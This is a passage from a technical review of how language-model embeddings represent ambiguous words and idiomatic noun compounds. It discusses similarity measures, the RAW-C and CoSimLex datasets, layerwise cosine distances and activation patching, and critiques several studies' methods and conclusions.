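| Random expression | 0.68 | 0.92 |

In Llama 2, the Affinity for *brain* over *silvery material* is 0.81 − 0.69 = 0.12. The model's vector for *grey matter* is therefore closer to that of *brain*, which has the right meaning, than to that of *silvery material*, which is built from synonyms of its words. The Scaled Similarity of *brain* is (0.81 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.13 / 0.32, or about 0.41. He and colleagues report 0.42, and the difference is small enough to come from rounding. *Brain* is thus about two fifths of the way from a random replacement to an identical vector, while *silvery material*, despite its raw similarity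 of 0.69, scores only about 0.03, barely better than a random replacement.

BERT's Affinity is 0.68 − 0.91 = −0.23, so its vector for *grey matter* is much closer to *silvery material* than to *brain*. But a random expression scores 0.92, so the high score for *silvery material* doesn't show that BERT represented the compound literally or connected *silvery* with *grey*. One possible explanation is that *brain* is a single word, while the other replacements have two words, like *grey matter*.

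The random replacement is a stricter baseline than Ethayarajh's. He compared random words from different sentences, but here the random expression replaces the target in the same sentence, so their similarity includes whatever the shared context adds. Garcia's results for *coach*, *bus* and *bicycle* showed that this contribution can be large.

Both measures have weaknesses. The size of an Affinity depends on how close together the vectors are. If a random replacement scores 0.68, another replacement can score at most 0.32 higher, but if the random one scores 0.95, the limit is 0.05. Scaled Similarity corrects for this by dividing by that limit, but the result becomes unstable when the limit is small. A replacement that scores 0.80 gets a Scaled Similarity of −1 if the random replacement scores 0.90, and −3 if it scores 0.95.

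Published values show this instability. For true synonyms in ordinary English sentences, BERT's Scaled Similarity averages 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.74, twice that of Word2Vec. A few strongly negative scores can therefore pull down a model's average, and the sign of a score is often easier to interpret than its size.

### Comparing with human ratings

A single compound proves little, so He and colleagues also checked whether a measure rises or falls with people's ratings of how compositional the compounds are. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the items. If there are n compounds without ties, and D is the difference between a compound's two ranks, then

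ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of D²) / [n(n² − 1)]

Suppose people and a model rank four compounds the same way, except that the middle two are swapped. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Because ρ depends only on order, it need not change when all similarities are squeezed between 0.90 and 0.95.

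A high correlation is not always good. *Grey matter* is idiomatic and *economic aid* is literal, but *grey matter* should be as close to *brain* as *economic aid* is to *financial assistance*. For true synonyms, the correlation between similarity and compositionality should therefore be about 0. For most models, He and colleagues found a clearly positive correlation, which means that the vectors match synonyms better when the compound is literal.

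Replacing each word with a synonym roughly preserves the meaning of *wedding day* (*marriage date*) but loses that of *eager beaver* (*restless rodent*). As compositionality rises, a compound should therefore be more similar to its word-by-word replacement, and the Affinity for the true synonym over that replacement should fall, giving a negative correlation. Random replacements should be equally bad for every compound, so their correlation should be near 0.

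Where the expected correlation is 0, a result near 0 is ambiguous because rank correlation ignores how high the similarity scores are. A model that gave every true synonym a low similarity, in no particular order, would also score about 0. A model passes only if its correlation is near 0 and its similarities are all high.

### Standardising the dimensions

Affinity and Scaled Similarity still use the ordinary cosine, so a dominant dimension can distort them. Timkey and van Schijndel's main remedy is to standardise each dimension over a large sample of tokens:

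z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is a token's value in that dimension, μ is the average value and σ is the standard deviation. Subtracting μ removes the part that all tokens share. Dividing by σ gives every dimension the same spread, so none outweighs the rest merely because its numbers are larger. The division is needed because, after subtraction alone, one to three dimensions still controlled the similarities in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

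Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether standardising helped by comparing the models' similarities for 4,577 word pairs with human ratings. They represented each word by its average vector over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising improved agreement with the ratings in almost every layer, though not in the early layers of BERT. The later layers then did about as well as the middle ones, so their apparent decline had largely been an effect of the measure. However, averaging removes the influence of particular sentences, so this test shows better agreement only about words in general, not about words in context.

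Standardising also gives every dimension equal weight, though the model may rely on some much more than others. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity had little effect on the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. That doesn't hold for all newer models. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined dimensions that have extreme values for most inputs in the last layers of eight models. Setting just 12 of these dimensions to zero in Llama-3-8B lowered its accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.2 to 41.8 per cent, though in Gemma the loss was only 0.4 points.

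In most of the models, these dimensions raised the probability of common words such as *the* and *in*. Standardising reduces their influence, which is reasonable when testing word meaning, but the standardised similarities may be a worse guide to what the model will predict.

He and colleagues checked how much their own results would change by comparing the similarities between compounds and their true synonyms before and after standardising. The rank correlations were mostly above 0.85, and the lowest was 0.65, for whole sentences in Llama 2 when the context was uninformative. This suggests that standardising largely preserves the order of the compounds. But they ran the check only for true synonyms, so it doesn't show whether *grey matter* would still be closer to *silvery material* than to *brain* in BERT if every dimension had the same weight.

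## One ambiguous word in two sentences

In *He saw a furry bat* and *He saw a wooden bat*, the word before *bat* determines whether it means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Both sentences come from the dataset that Trott and Bergen (2021) introduced in *RAW-C*. Researchers can test whether a model's two vectors for *bat* differ, and use the dataset's human ratings to test whether they differ by the right amount.

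### Fruit bats and baseball bats

The other two sentences for *bat* are *He saw a fruit bat* and *He saw a baseball bat*. Of the dataset's 112 words, 38 are homonyms, whose two meanings are unrelated, like those of *bat*. The other 74 are polysemes, whose meanings are related, like *lamb* the animal and *lamb* the meat. Trott and Bergen took the classification from dictionaries, which give homonyms separate entries.

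Seventy-seven students rated pairs of sentences from 0 (totally unrelated) to 4 (same meaning). The median was 4 when the sense stayed the same and 1 when it changed. Among pairs with different senses, the median was 0 for homonyms and 2 for polysemes, so the students distinguished degrees of difference. They also agreed well; on average, one student's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the mean of everyone else's.

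The models did worse, with correlations between vector distance and rated relatedness of −0.58 for BERT and −0.53 for ELMo. A more negative correlation is better here, because less related uses should be further apart. Both models placed uses with the same sense closer together than uses with different senses, but neither reliably placed the two senses of a homonym further apart than those of a polyseme. Together, the two models' distances explained 37 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Two facts alone, whether the sense was the same and whether the word was a homonym or a polyseme, explained 66 per cent.

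Cosine distance underestimated how related people found uses of a word with the same sense, and overestimated how related they found the two senses of a homonym. Trott and Bergen infer that people draw on rough categories of meaning, which shrink differences within a sense and exaggerate differences between senses. The rating scale may also have contributed, since its top score was "same meaning", which could lead people to give *fruit bat* and *furry bat* that score even if they pictured the two animals differently.

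Larger models come closer to the human ratings. Rivière and Trott used the noun items, in which the clue comes first, to test Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At its best layer, the smallest model explained 15 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 52 per cent for the model with 410 million parameters and 60 per cent for the best model, which had 6.9 billion. The human benchmark was 64 per cent. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores slightly inflates the results, but it can't explain the fourfold difference between the smallest model and the best one.

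RAW-C shows that the word before *bat* changes the vector for *bat* in roughly the right way. Word association could still explain this, since *baseball bat* is a familiar expression. But the pairs with the same sense rule out the simplest explanation, that the model just mixes some of the neighbouring word into its vector for *bat*. Changing *fruit* to *furry* and changing *fruit* to *wooden* both replace the neighbour, yet the vector usually moves less when the sense stays the same, as with *furry*.

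### Two words in one passage

Context can also change how similar two different words seem. *CoSimLex* (Armendariz et al., 2019) gives the example of butter, margarine and olive oil. Butter and margarine seem alike in a text about baking because both are solid, while margarine and olive oil seem alike in a text about vegan cooking because both come from plants. None of the words changes its dictionary sense, so a test that only checks whether two senses match would miss the effect.

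CoSimLex contains 340 English word pairs, with smaller sets in Croatian, Slovene and Finnish. Each pair occurs in two three-sentence passages from Wikipedia, and both words appear in both passages. People rated how similar the two words were in each passage. To make them read the passage, the researchers first asked for two words "inspired by" it, then highlighted the pair. An older dataset highlighted the words from the start and put each in its own sentence. Individual raters of that dataset had an average correlation of only 0.52 with the other raters, while Word2Vec, which ignores context, reached 0.65. In CoSimLex, agreement between raters was 0.77.

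In *SemEval-2020 Task 3*, Armendariz, Purver and colleagues (2020) give the example of *man* and *warrior*, which scored 7.88 out of 10 for similarity in one passage and 3.27 in the other. The pair scored 4.72 without a passage. Scores for the English pairs changed by an average of 2.16 points, and the change was statistically significant for 61 per cent of the pairs.

A model can be scored on the ratings themselves or on the change between passages. If x is the change a model predicts for a pair and y is the change in the human ratings, the score for change is

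r = (sum of x × y) / √[(sum of x²) × (sum of y²)]

Unlike an ordinary correlation, this score does not first subtract the average from each list, so a model must predict whether similarity rises or falls as well as which pairs change more than others. A static model always predicts zero change and gets no credit, although it can do reasonably well on the ratings themselves. The organisers opened the task to other researchers and received 15 submissions. These clearly outscored the baselines, but hardly any were strong across several languages or on both kinds of score.

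CoSimLex is harder to interpret than RAW-C because the two passages have little in common except the pair of words. For the pair *man* and *warrior*, the "young men" and the "two warriors" in the first passage are the same two people. In the second, a woman warrior protects the balance "between man and fox", where *man* means humankind. The drop in similarity could come from the change in the sense of *man*, from the words no longer referring to the same people, or from both.

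To find passages likely to produce a contrast, the researchers used ELMo and BERT to pick four of the eight candidates for each English pair, and an expert then chose two of the eight. BERT's score on these passages may therefore differ from its score on passages chosen without using the model.

### How much a vector varies within one sense

A good representation should also stay fairly stable when the word's meaning stays the same. Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Lost in Context?*, measured this in a collection of ordinary text with sense labels for about 274,000 word occurrences. They took vectors from the last layer of seven models and compared occurrences of the same word in the same sense. Their baseline was the average similarity of 10,000 random words. The last column below rescales the result in the same way as Scaled Similarity, with 0 for random words and 1 for identical vectors.

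| Model | Same word, same sense | Random words | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| SenseBERT | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| XLNet | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

Wang and Zhang conclude that the vectors are generally consistent within a sense, but least distinct from random words in XLNet and GPT-2. For GPT-2, the conclusion depends on the scale. Its similarity is only 0.02 above the baseline, but the largest possible gap is 0.03. After rescaling, GPT-2 has the highest score in the table, though with rounding alone the true value could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.86. SenseBERT, which learned to predict broad categories of meaning as well as words, has the widest gap before rescaling.

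Average similarity varied widely between words. In BERT, occurrences of *bear* in the sense of "have", as in *bear the stamp*, had an average similarity of only 0.385, below the 0.47 for random words, while occurrences of *petitioner* scored 0.991. The vectors were more stable for nouns, for words with few senses and in short sentences.

A word's position also affected its vector. The three most stable words in BERT all came first in their sentences, and Wang and Zhang found that first words tend to have similar vectors whatever they mean. They tested the effect of this on Word-in-Context, using the cosine similarity of BERT's vectors to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. When the word came first in both, this method was right 53.5 per cent of the time, close to chance, compared with 67.9 per cent for the other pairs. Putting quotation marks around each sentence raised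 the first figure to 61.9 per cent and hardly changed the second. The quotation marks don't change the word's meaning, so the low score was partly due to the word's position.

Wang and Zhang didn't compare the same word in different senses, so their table can't show whether the stability depends on the sense or only on the word. A static model would score 1 in the first column for every word, including ambiguous ones. Their measurements are most useful as a baseline for studies in which the sense changes.

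### Distances that peak in the middle layers

Scott and colleagues compared ambiguous words across pairs of sentences in three left-to-right models: GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The words included homonyms such as *court*, in *The trial will be held in court tomorrow* and *They played basketball on the outdoor court*. The set also included older words with a newer meaning, such as *mouse*. The researchers measured the cosine distance between the word's two vectors at every layer and grouped the layers into early, middle and late. The table shows means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models.

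| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, homonyms | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, homonyms | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, homonyms | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reordered sentences | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |

In all three models, the distance rose and then partly fell across the layers, although in Qwen it rose again in the last layer. The words with newer meanings followed almost the same pattern. The reordered sentences, in which words such as *cat* kept their meaning, gave smaller distances at every layer of Llama, so a change of order can't account for the distances between homonyms.

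The researchers also estimated what the model would predict next if it stopped at each layer. They did this by multiplying the layer's vector by the matrix that the model uses at the end to turn its last vector into scores for words. To compare the predictions P and Q for the two sentences, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P, Q) = sum over all tokens of P × log(P / Q)

This measure is 0 when the predictions are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that are likely under P. In GPT-2 it averaged 2.08 in the early layers, 10.70 in the middle layers and 16.45 in the late layers, and it also grew with depth in Llama and Qwen. The predictions therefore became less alike in deeper layers, even though the vectors came closer together.

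A second experiment used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. Scott and colleagues replaced the target's vector in one sentence with its vector from the other, let the model finish its run, and counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens matched those for the sentence that supplied the vector. In GPT-2, about 34 per cent matched after a replacement in the early layers, 78 per cent in the middle layers and 97 per cent in the late layers. Llama and Qwen both reached about 95 per cent in their late layers.

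Scott and colleagues conclude that late layers still carry the difference in meaning, but in a form that cosine similarity only partly captures. If so, search engines and other systems that compare texts by cosine similarity in the last layers would underestimate how well a model separates senses. They suggest using middle layers or taking the model's predictions into account.

Their explanation would also account for a puzzling result in *Lost in Disambiguation* (Capone, Auriemma and colleagues, 2024). In that study, instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, rated how similar a word's meanings were in two sentences. The ratings correlated moderately with human ones but not at all with the similarity of the models' own vectors for the word. If the vectors converge in late layers while the predictions diverge, a model could give sensible ratings even though its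 vectors are similar.

### Do late layers hide the senses?

Some of the sentences can't have worked as intended. In at least three of the pairs used for the distance measurements, nothing before the target word distinguishes its two uses. Besides the pair about a pen, this is true of *They have a cast for acting* and *They have a cast for healing*, and of *The crane waded through the shallow water* and *The crane lifted the steel beam*. Yet all three pairs passed the check for different predictions, the *pen* and *cast* pairs in every model and the *crane* pair in GPT-2 and Llama.

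If the other vectors came from the target word, three pairs out of about 160 would barely affect the averages. It would be more serious if the check, and perhaps the measurements, used a later position in every pair. The small distance in GPT-2's early layers could result from measuring at either the target word or the final full stop, since both sentences in a pair contain both.

The patching experiment used a separate list of sentences, which doesn't include the paper's example pair about going to the bank for money or for fishing. The list does include *The steep bank holds the water* and *The local bank holds my money*. All the pairs that passed the checks differ before the target word, but the difference doesn't always settle the meaning. In *The blue pen writes very smoothly* and *The large pen holds many pigs*, the model has only *blue* or *large* as context when it reaches *pen*.

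Many of these pairs also change the word's part of speech. The pair *The metal can holds tomato soup* and *Yes I can help you now* passed for all three models, as did similar pairs with *bear*, *book*, *fly* and *train*. Nouns and verbs are followed by different words for grammatical reasons, so copying one vector over the other would change the predictions even if the model represented nothing else about the meaning. The selection rules favour such pairs because they require clearly different predictions and less than 40 per cent overlap between the most probable tokens. Since a pair can overlap by almost 40 per cent before any swap, an overlap of 34 per cent after an early swap may not show any effect.

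The high overlap in late layers is almost inevitable. In a transformer's last layer, the vector at a position completely determines the prediction there, so copying the vector copies the prediction. Swapping the target's vector in that layer would not affect predictions at later words, because no layer remains to pass the information along. We can therefore infer from the overlap of 95 per cent or more that the researchers read the predictions at the position they patched. The result in the middle layers is more informative, because the remaining layers could still draw on the earlier words of the receiving sentence, yet about three quarters of GPT-2's top predictions followed the copied vector.

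A late fall in distance also doesn't show that the senses converge. In Llama, the median distance fell between the middle and late layers by 12 per cent for homonyms and by 15 per cent for words that kept their meaning in the reordered sentences. The two groups remained almost equally distinct, since the reported effect sizes imply that a homonym distance exceeded a reordering distance about 95 per cent of the time in the middle layers and 94 per cent in the late ones. Wang and Zhang had also found that uses with the same sense were less similar in the middle layers than at the bottom, then became more similar again. The rise and fall in distance may therefore be a general feature of how vectors change with depth.

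In GPT-2, crowding may account for some of the fall, since Ethayarajh found far more of it in the last layer than in the middle ones. Scott and colleagues didn't subtract a baseline for crowding. They argue that doing so wouldn't change their conclusion, because other research on left-to-right models found the most crowding in the middle layers, where the homonyms were furthest apart. However, Ethayarajh's measurements of GPT-2 don't show that pattern.

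The growth in KL divergence is also hard to interpret, because the predictions depend on the length of a vector and cosine similarity ignores it. Suppose a model had two possible next words and gave them scores of 1 and 0 after one sentence and 0 and 1 after the other. The KL divergence between the predictions would be about 0.46. If all the scores were ten times larger, the KL divergence would be about 10, but the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores would stay the same.

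These models normally rescale a vector before turning it into scores, but Scott and colleagues don't mention that step. If they left it out, longer vectors in later layers would produce more extreme predictions and a larger divergence, even if the difference in meaning stayed the same. This is plausible because their figures are remarkably large for predictions of the word after *bank*. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 16.45 means that the tokens favoured after one sentence are typically about 14 million times less probable after the other.

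One GPT-2 result supports their caution about cosine. The cosine distance between the two lists of word scores kept rising through the late layers. For the words with newer meanings, it went from 0.101 to 0.290 to 0.410. Multiplying a vector by a matrix can't add information, so the late vectors must still have contained the difference, and cosine similarity on the raw vectors didn't fully reflect it. In Llama and Qwen, however, the distance between the scores also fell in the late layers.

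A direct test of whether cosine stops distinguishing the senses would compare same-sense pairs with different-sense pairs at each layer. Rivière and Trott came close by comparing distances with human ratings, and their results don't show a general decline. The best layer was the third in the smallest Pythia model but the last in the 410-million-parameter model. So late-layer cosine can understate how well a model separates senses, but the extent depends on the model, and Scott and colleagues haven't shown that this usually happens.

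Their account of Capone and colleagues' results is therefore only one possibility. In that study, a model could use both complete sentences when it gave its rating, but its vector for the target word could reflect only the words before it. If the clues often came after the target, the ratings and the vectors would disagree even if cosine worked perfectly. Crowding is a less obvious explanation, since two of the three models showed little of it and the third a moderate amount.

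In a survey of research on word senses, Navigli reports that the best commercial models now identify senses about as well as specialised systems, but still have trouble with less common senses. We would expect this if the models sometimes fall back on a word's most familiar meaning.

### Changing the model instead of the sentence

Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, look for word senses without measuring distances between vectors. They perturb the model and leave the test sentences unchanged.

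They start with a single example, such as *A duck quacks*, and train the model briefly, usually for one to five steps, to prefer the made-up word *glam* to *duck* in that sentence. They then check where else *glam* has become more probable relative to *duck*. If the model treats the bird and the food as separate senses, the change should spread to *The duck led her ducklings* more than to a sentence about roast duck. For each test sentence, they calculate

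transfer = log [p(glam) / p(duck)] after training − log [p(glam) / p(duck)] before training

where p is the probability that the model gives a word in that sentence. A positive value means that the training has spread to the sentence.

Rozner and Shain applied this to 20 nouns with two to five senses each, using 100 Wikipedia sentences per noun. Their score is, in effect, the chance that two sentences using a noun in the same sense show more transfer than two using it in different senses, so guessing would score 0.5. They calculated the same score for cosine similarity, at the last layer and at whichever layer worked best.

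| Model | Transfer | Transfer, untrained model | Cosine, best layer | Cosine, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 0.692 | 0.563 | 0.713 | 0.693 |
| ModernBERT, base | 0.829 | 0.556 | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| ModernBERT, large | 0.871 | 0.553 | 0.801 | 0.769 |
| RoBERTa, base | 0.811 | 0.502 | 0.798 | 0.759 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.845 | 0.515 | 0.889 | 0.816 |

Transfer beat the best layer's cosine in three of the five models. It stayed close to chance in models with random weights, so the method itself doesn't create the senses it finds. On the claim about late layers, the last two columns show that cosine scored 0.02 to 0.07 lower in the last layer than in the best one. Cosine in the last layer therefore does understate the separation of senses in these models, but it still picks up most of it.

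Transfer may measure more than the word's senses. To calculate the probability of *duck*, a BERT-style model fills a blank using only the surrounding words. *Glam* may therefore spread from one sentence about ducks to another because both describe birds near water, whether or not the model has a separate representation for that sense of *duck*. Comparing how far *glam* spreads to other sentences about ducks with how far it spreads to similar sentences about geese would help separate the two explanations.

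The test sentences also come from ordinary text, in which the surrounding words usually make the sense obvious, so the results don't separate lexical cues from semantic ones. In a left-to-right model, the probability of *duck* can't depend on words that come after it. Rozner and Shain therefore used models that use the words on both sides, and they suggest that giving a left-to-right model the sentence twice might also work.

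## One sentence with the noun compound replaced

Replacing *eager beaver* with *hard worker* in *Eric was being an eager beaver* keeps most of the meaning, while replacing it with *restless rodent* loses it. This test changes the target and keeps the context the same, unlike the sentence pairs for *bat* and *court*. A model that represents the compound's meaning should give *eager beaver* a vector close to that of *hard worker* and further from that of *restless rodent*.

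He and colleagues ran this kind of test on nine models, including Word2Vec, Llama 2 and OpenAI's embeddings. They concluded that none of the models represents idiomatic meaning accurately, and that contextual models do no better than static ones. Their figures support the first conclusion better than the second.

### The compounds and their ratings

The test grew out of two 2021 studies by Garcia and colleagues. In one, they collected the human ratings of idiomaticity. In the other, they wrote the first replacement sentences, 9,220 in all, and tried them on GloVe, ELMo and three versions of BERT. Wei He and the same researchers then added more replacements and models, and published the results in *Computational Linguistics* in June 2025.

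Their dataset covers 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds. Language experts classed 103 of the English compounds as idiomatic, 88 as partly idiomatic and 89 as compositional, and the Portuguese set has 60 of each. Every compound appears in five contexts. Three are sentences from real text. The other two, *This is an eager beaver* and *This is what an eager beaver is supposed to be*, give almost no clue to the meaning. Each context comes in 14 versions, one with the compound and 13 with replacements, which makes 70 sentences per compound and 32,200 in total. The two uninformative contexts gave similar results, so the published figures use only the shorter one.

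More than 400 people rated the English sentences on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and each sentence received about ten ratings. The 33 people who rated the Portuguese sentences agreed more (0.52, against 0.30 in English) but used less of the scale. Their average ratings ran from 1.52 for idiomatic compounds to 3.61 for compositional ones, compared with 0.95 to 4.13 in English. Correlations with the Portuguese ratings may be weaker simply because their average ratings vary less across compounds.

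A compound's rating usually changed little from one sentence to another. For 86 per cent of the English compounds, the averages for the three sentences had a standard deviation below 0.6. *Firing line* varied more. Its rating was 1.25 where it meant exposure to criticism and 2.7 where it meant a position in a battle. Garcia and colleagues found that the models' vectors did not vary more for compounds whose ratings varied more. However, much of the variation in human ratings may be noise, and He and colleagues use one average score per compound.

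### Four ways to replace *front man*

One of the natural sentences is *John Paul II was an effective front man for the catholic church*. The table shows what replaces *front man* in the other versions and how similar each new vector should be to the original's if the model represents the compound's meaning.

| Replacement | In place of *front man* | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| True synonym | *representative* | High for every compound |
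| One component | *man* or *front* | High only if that word carries most of the meaning |
| Synonym of each component | *forepart woman* | High for compositional compounds, low for idiomatic ones |
| Random words | *battlefront serviceman* | Low for every compound |

The researchers based the true synonym on the paraphrases that raters suggested most often. The single component is whichever word preserves more of the compound's meaning, so *crocodile tears* becomes *tears*. The similarity should rise with the compositionality rating, because *aid* can stand in for *economic aid* but neither *wet* nor *blanket* can stand in for *wet blanket*. To replace the words one by one, the researchers chose synonyms of each word's most common meaning from dictionaries and WordNet, a database of English words and their senses.

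Some of the replacements are also rough, as with *front man*. *Woman* is not a synonym of *man*, and the random phrase happens to contain both *front* and *man* inside longer words. Each compound has five random phrases, though, so one unlucky choice has a limited effect on the average.

### Long sentences hide the replacement

High similarity between whole sentences is weak evidence of how well a model handles the compound, because random replacements score almost as high as true synonyms. When a synonym replaced the compound in natural English sentences, the average similarity was 0.985 in Word2Vec, 0.988 in BERT and 0.992 in Llama 2. When random words replaced it, the averages were 0.984, 0.979 and 0.980.

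They come mostly from lexical overlap. A sentence's vector is the average of its word vectors, and the natural English sentences have 23.4 words on average, so replacing two words leaves more than 91 per cent of the sentence unchanged. A simple case shows the effect. Suppose that every word in a static model has a vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. If two sentences of n words differ in two of them, then

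cos = (n − 2) / n

If word vectors were at right angles to each other, the similarity would be 0.60 for a five-word sentence and 0.91 for a 23-word sentence, whatever the replaced words mean. Real vectors aren't at right angles, so actual scores are higher, but they also rise with sentence length. In Word2Vec, random replacements scored 0.80 in the five-word context and 0.98 in the natural sentences.

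He and colleagues measured this effect by correlating similarity with the length of the natural sentences. The table gives the rank correlations for English.

| Model | True synonym | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| GloVe | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| ELMo | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.44 | 0.80 |

A static model can't avoid this effect. In a contextual model, a nonsensical phrase could also change the vectors of the words around it, so even a long sentence could have a clearly different average. The weaker correlations in Llama 2 suggest that this happens to some extent, but sentence length still matters.

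Differences between the models are also easy to miss in the raw similarities. In Word2Vec, random words moved the sentence vector barely further than a true synonym did (cosine distances of 0.016 and 0.015). The distances were 0.021 and 0.012 in BERT, and 0.020 and 0.008 in Llama 2, where random words moved the vector two and a half times as far as true synonyms did. Even this difference looks negligible because the words the sentences share keep it in the second decimal place.

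### The compound's own vector

To reduce the influence of shared words, He and colleagues also compared just the vectors of the compound and its replacement, each taken from its own sentence. These are the average similarities for natural English sentences.

| Model | True synonym | One component | Synonym of each component | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
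| GloVe | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ELMo | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

In every model, a single component is closer to the compound than the true synonym is. By these measurements, *man* is a better substitute for *front man* than *representative* is. Averaging the word vectors accounts for part of this. If *front* and *man* had vectors of equal length at right angles, their average would still have a similarity of 0.71 to each of them. The weak correlation between the component's similarity and compositionality is more telling. It was 0.17 in BERT and 0.15 in Llama 2, so dropping a word from an idiomatic compound changed the vector almost as little as dropping one from a compositional compound.

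True synonyms scored about the same as word-by-word replacements in these five models, with an average Affinity for the synonym over the replacement between −0.02 and 0.02. The average Affinity for the synonym over random words was only 0.02 to 0.07. By definition, these averages should equal the gaps between the columns in the table, but most are only about half as large. For GloVe, the gap between true synonyms and random words is 0.14, but the published Affinity is 0.07. Either way, the averages are small compared with the variation between compounds (standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.18).

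An average near zero could mean that a model handles half the compounds well and the other half badly. The ranking of compounds by BERT's Affinity suggests that it handles idiomatic compounds worse than the others. *Video game* came first with 0.44 and *parking lot* had 0.40. The first idiomatic compound, *box office* in the sense of a film's popularity, came 53rd with 0.24. Seven of the ten lowest were idiomatic, including *agony aunt*, an advice columnist, with −0.29.

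### Idiomatic compounds do worst

If the models represented idiomatic meanings, Affinity for the true synonym over the word-by-word replacement would fall as compositionality rose. The table gives the correlations that He and colleagues found in English. The last column excludes compounds that share a word with their true synonym.

| Model | Natural sentences | Uninformative context | Natural sentences, no shared words |
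|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| ELMo | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 | 0.17 | 0.23 | Not significant |

All the reported correlations are positive, which is the wrong direction. This can happen when a model only averages the usual meanings of words, as the static models do. Such a model will place *economic aid* close to its true synonym, *financial assistance*, because the synonym is practically a word-by-word replacement. But it has no basis for placing *eager beaver* near *hard worker*, because nothing in *hard worker* is related to beavers. ELMo and BERT could have used the rest of the sentence to do better, but their correlations are almost the same as those of the static models, Word2Vec and GloVe. This is the best evidence in the study that ELMo and BERT also rely mainly on lexical cues when they represent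 compounds.

Affinity over random words had a correlation with compositionality of 0.60 in Word2Vec, 0.69 in BERT and 0.39 in Llama 2. This also differs from the expected result, which was no correlation, since a true synonym should beat random words for every compound.

Shared words offer a simpler explanation. People are more likely to keep a word when they paraphrase a compositional compound, as in *research facility* for *research lab*, so overlap alone could produce a positive correlation. Garcia and colleagues noticed in 2021 that, of the 50 English compounds most similar to their true synonyms, 47 shared a word or part of a word with them, as *music journalist* does with *music reporter* and *ghost town* with *abandoned town*. When He and colleagues removed the compounds with this overlap, the correlation fell by about a quarter in BERT and a third in GloVe but remained clearly positive.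 Overlap therefore explains some of the effect in these two models and may explain all of it in Llama 2.

The quality of the synonyms is harder to rule out as an explanation. The true synonym for *wet blanket* is *loser*, but a loser doesn't necessarily spoil anyone's fun. Idiomatic compounds may be harder to paraphrase exactly, so even a perfect model would give their synonyms lower similarity scores. Human ratings of how well each synonym matches its compound would show how large this effect is. Poor synonyms probably can't explain the whole pattern, because even a poor synonym should score higher than a phrase with an unrelated meaning. In the 2021 study, multilingual BERT gave *loser* a similarity of 0.77 to *wet blanket* and gave *damp cloak* 0.91.

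### What an informative context adds

A static model gives the same result in both contexts, apart from small differences when a compound is plural. A contextual model should do better in natural sentences, because an uninformative sentence like *This is an eager beaver* doesn't show whether the subject is a person or an animal. Yet BERT's correlation, which was in the wrong direction, was slightly stronger in natural sentences than in uninformative ones. He and colleagues conclude that the natural sentences gave the models no real advantage.

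The 2021 results support the same conclusion. Garcia and colleagues compared each compound's vector in isolation with its vector in context. In the BERT models, the similarity was generally above 0.8. In natural sentences, the isolated compound was about as close to the compound in context as its true synonym was, and in the uninformative context it was closer. They expected context to have a large effect on ambiguous compounds such as *bad apple*, which can mean a troublemaker or a rotten fruit. But its similarity to the isolated compound differed by only 0.06 between the natural and uninformative contexts, compared with 0.16 for *melting pot*, which is less ambiguous.

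However, the average similarities in the 2025 study show that BERT did make some use of the natural sentences.

| BERT, English | True synonym | Synonym of each component | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative context | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Natural sentences | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

BERT hardly distinguished the three replacements in the uninformative context but ranked them in the right order in natural sentences. The true synonym probably stayed closest because it fits the sentence best, while replacing *police car* with a phrase such as *supermarket city* makes little sense there. The change was smaller for Llama 2, where the true synonym's lead over random words grew from 0.04 to 0.07.

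This extra information seems to have helped most with compositional compounds. In BERT, the correlation between compositionality and Affinity over random words rose from 0.59 in the uninformative context to 0.69 in natural sentences. So the context affected the vectors but didn't close the gap between idiomatic and compositional compounds.

### Does Llama 2 fit the pattern?

He and colleagues write that static and contextual models perform comparably, however contextualised they are. That is a fair description of ELMo and BERT, but Llama 2 differs from them in several ways that the averages across all models hide.

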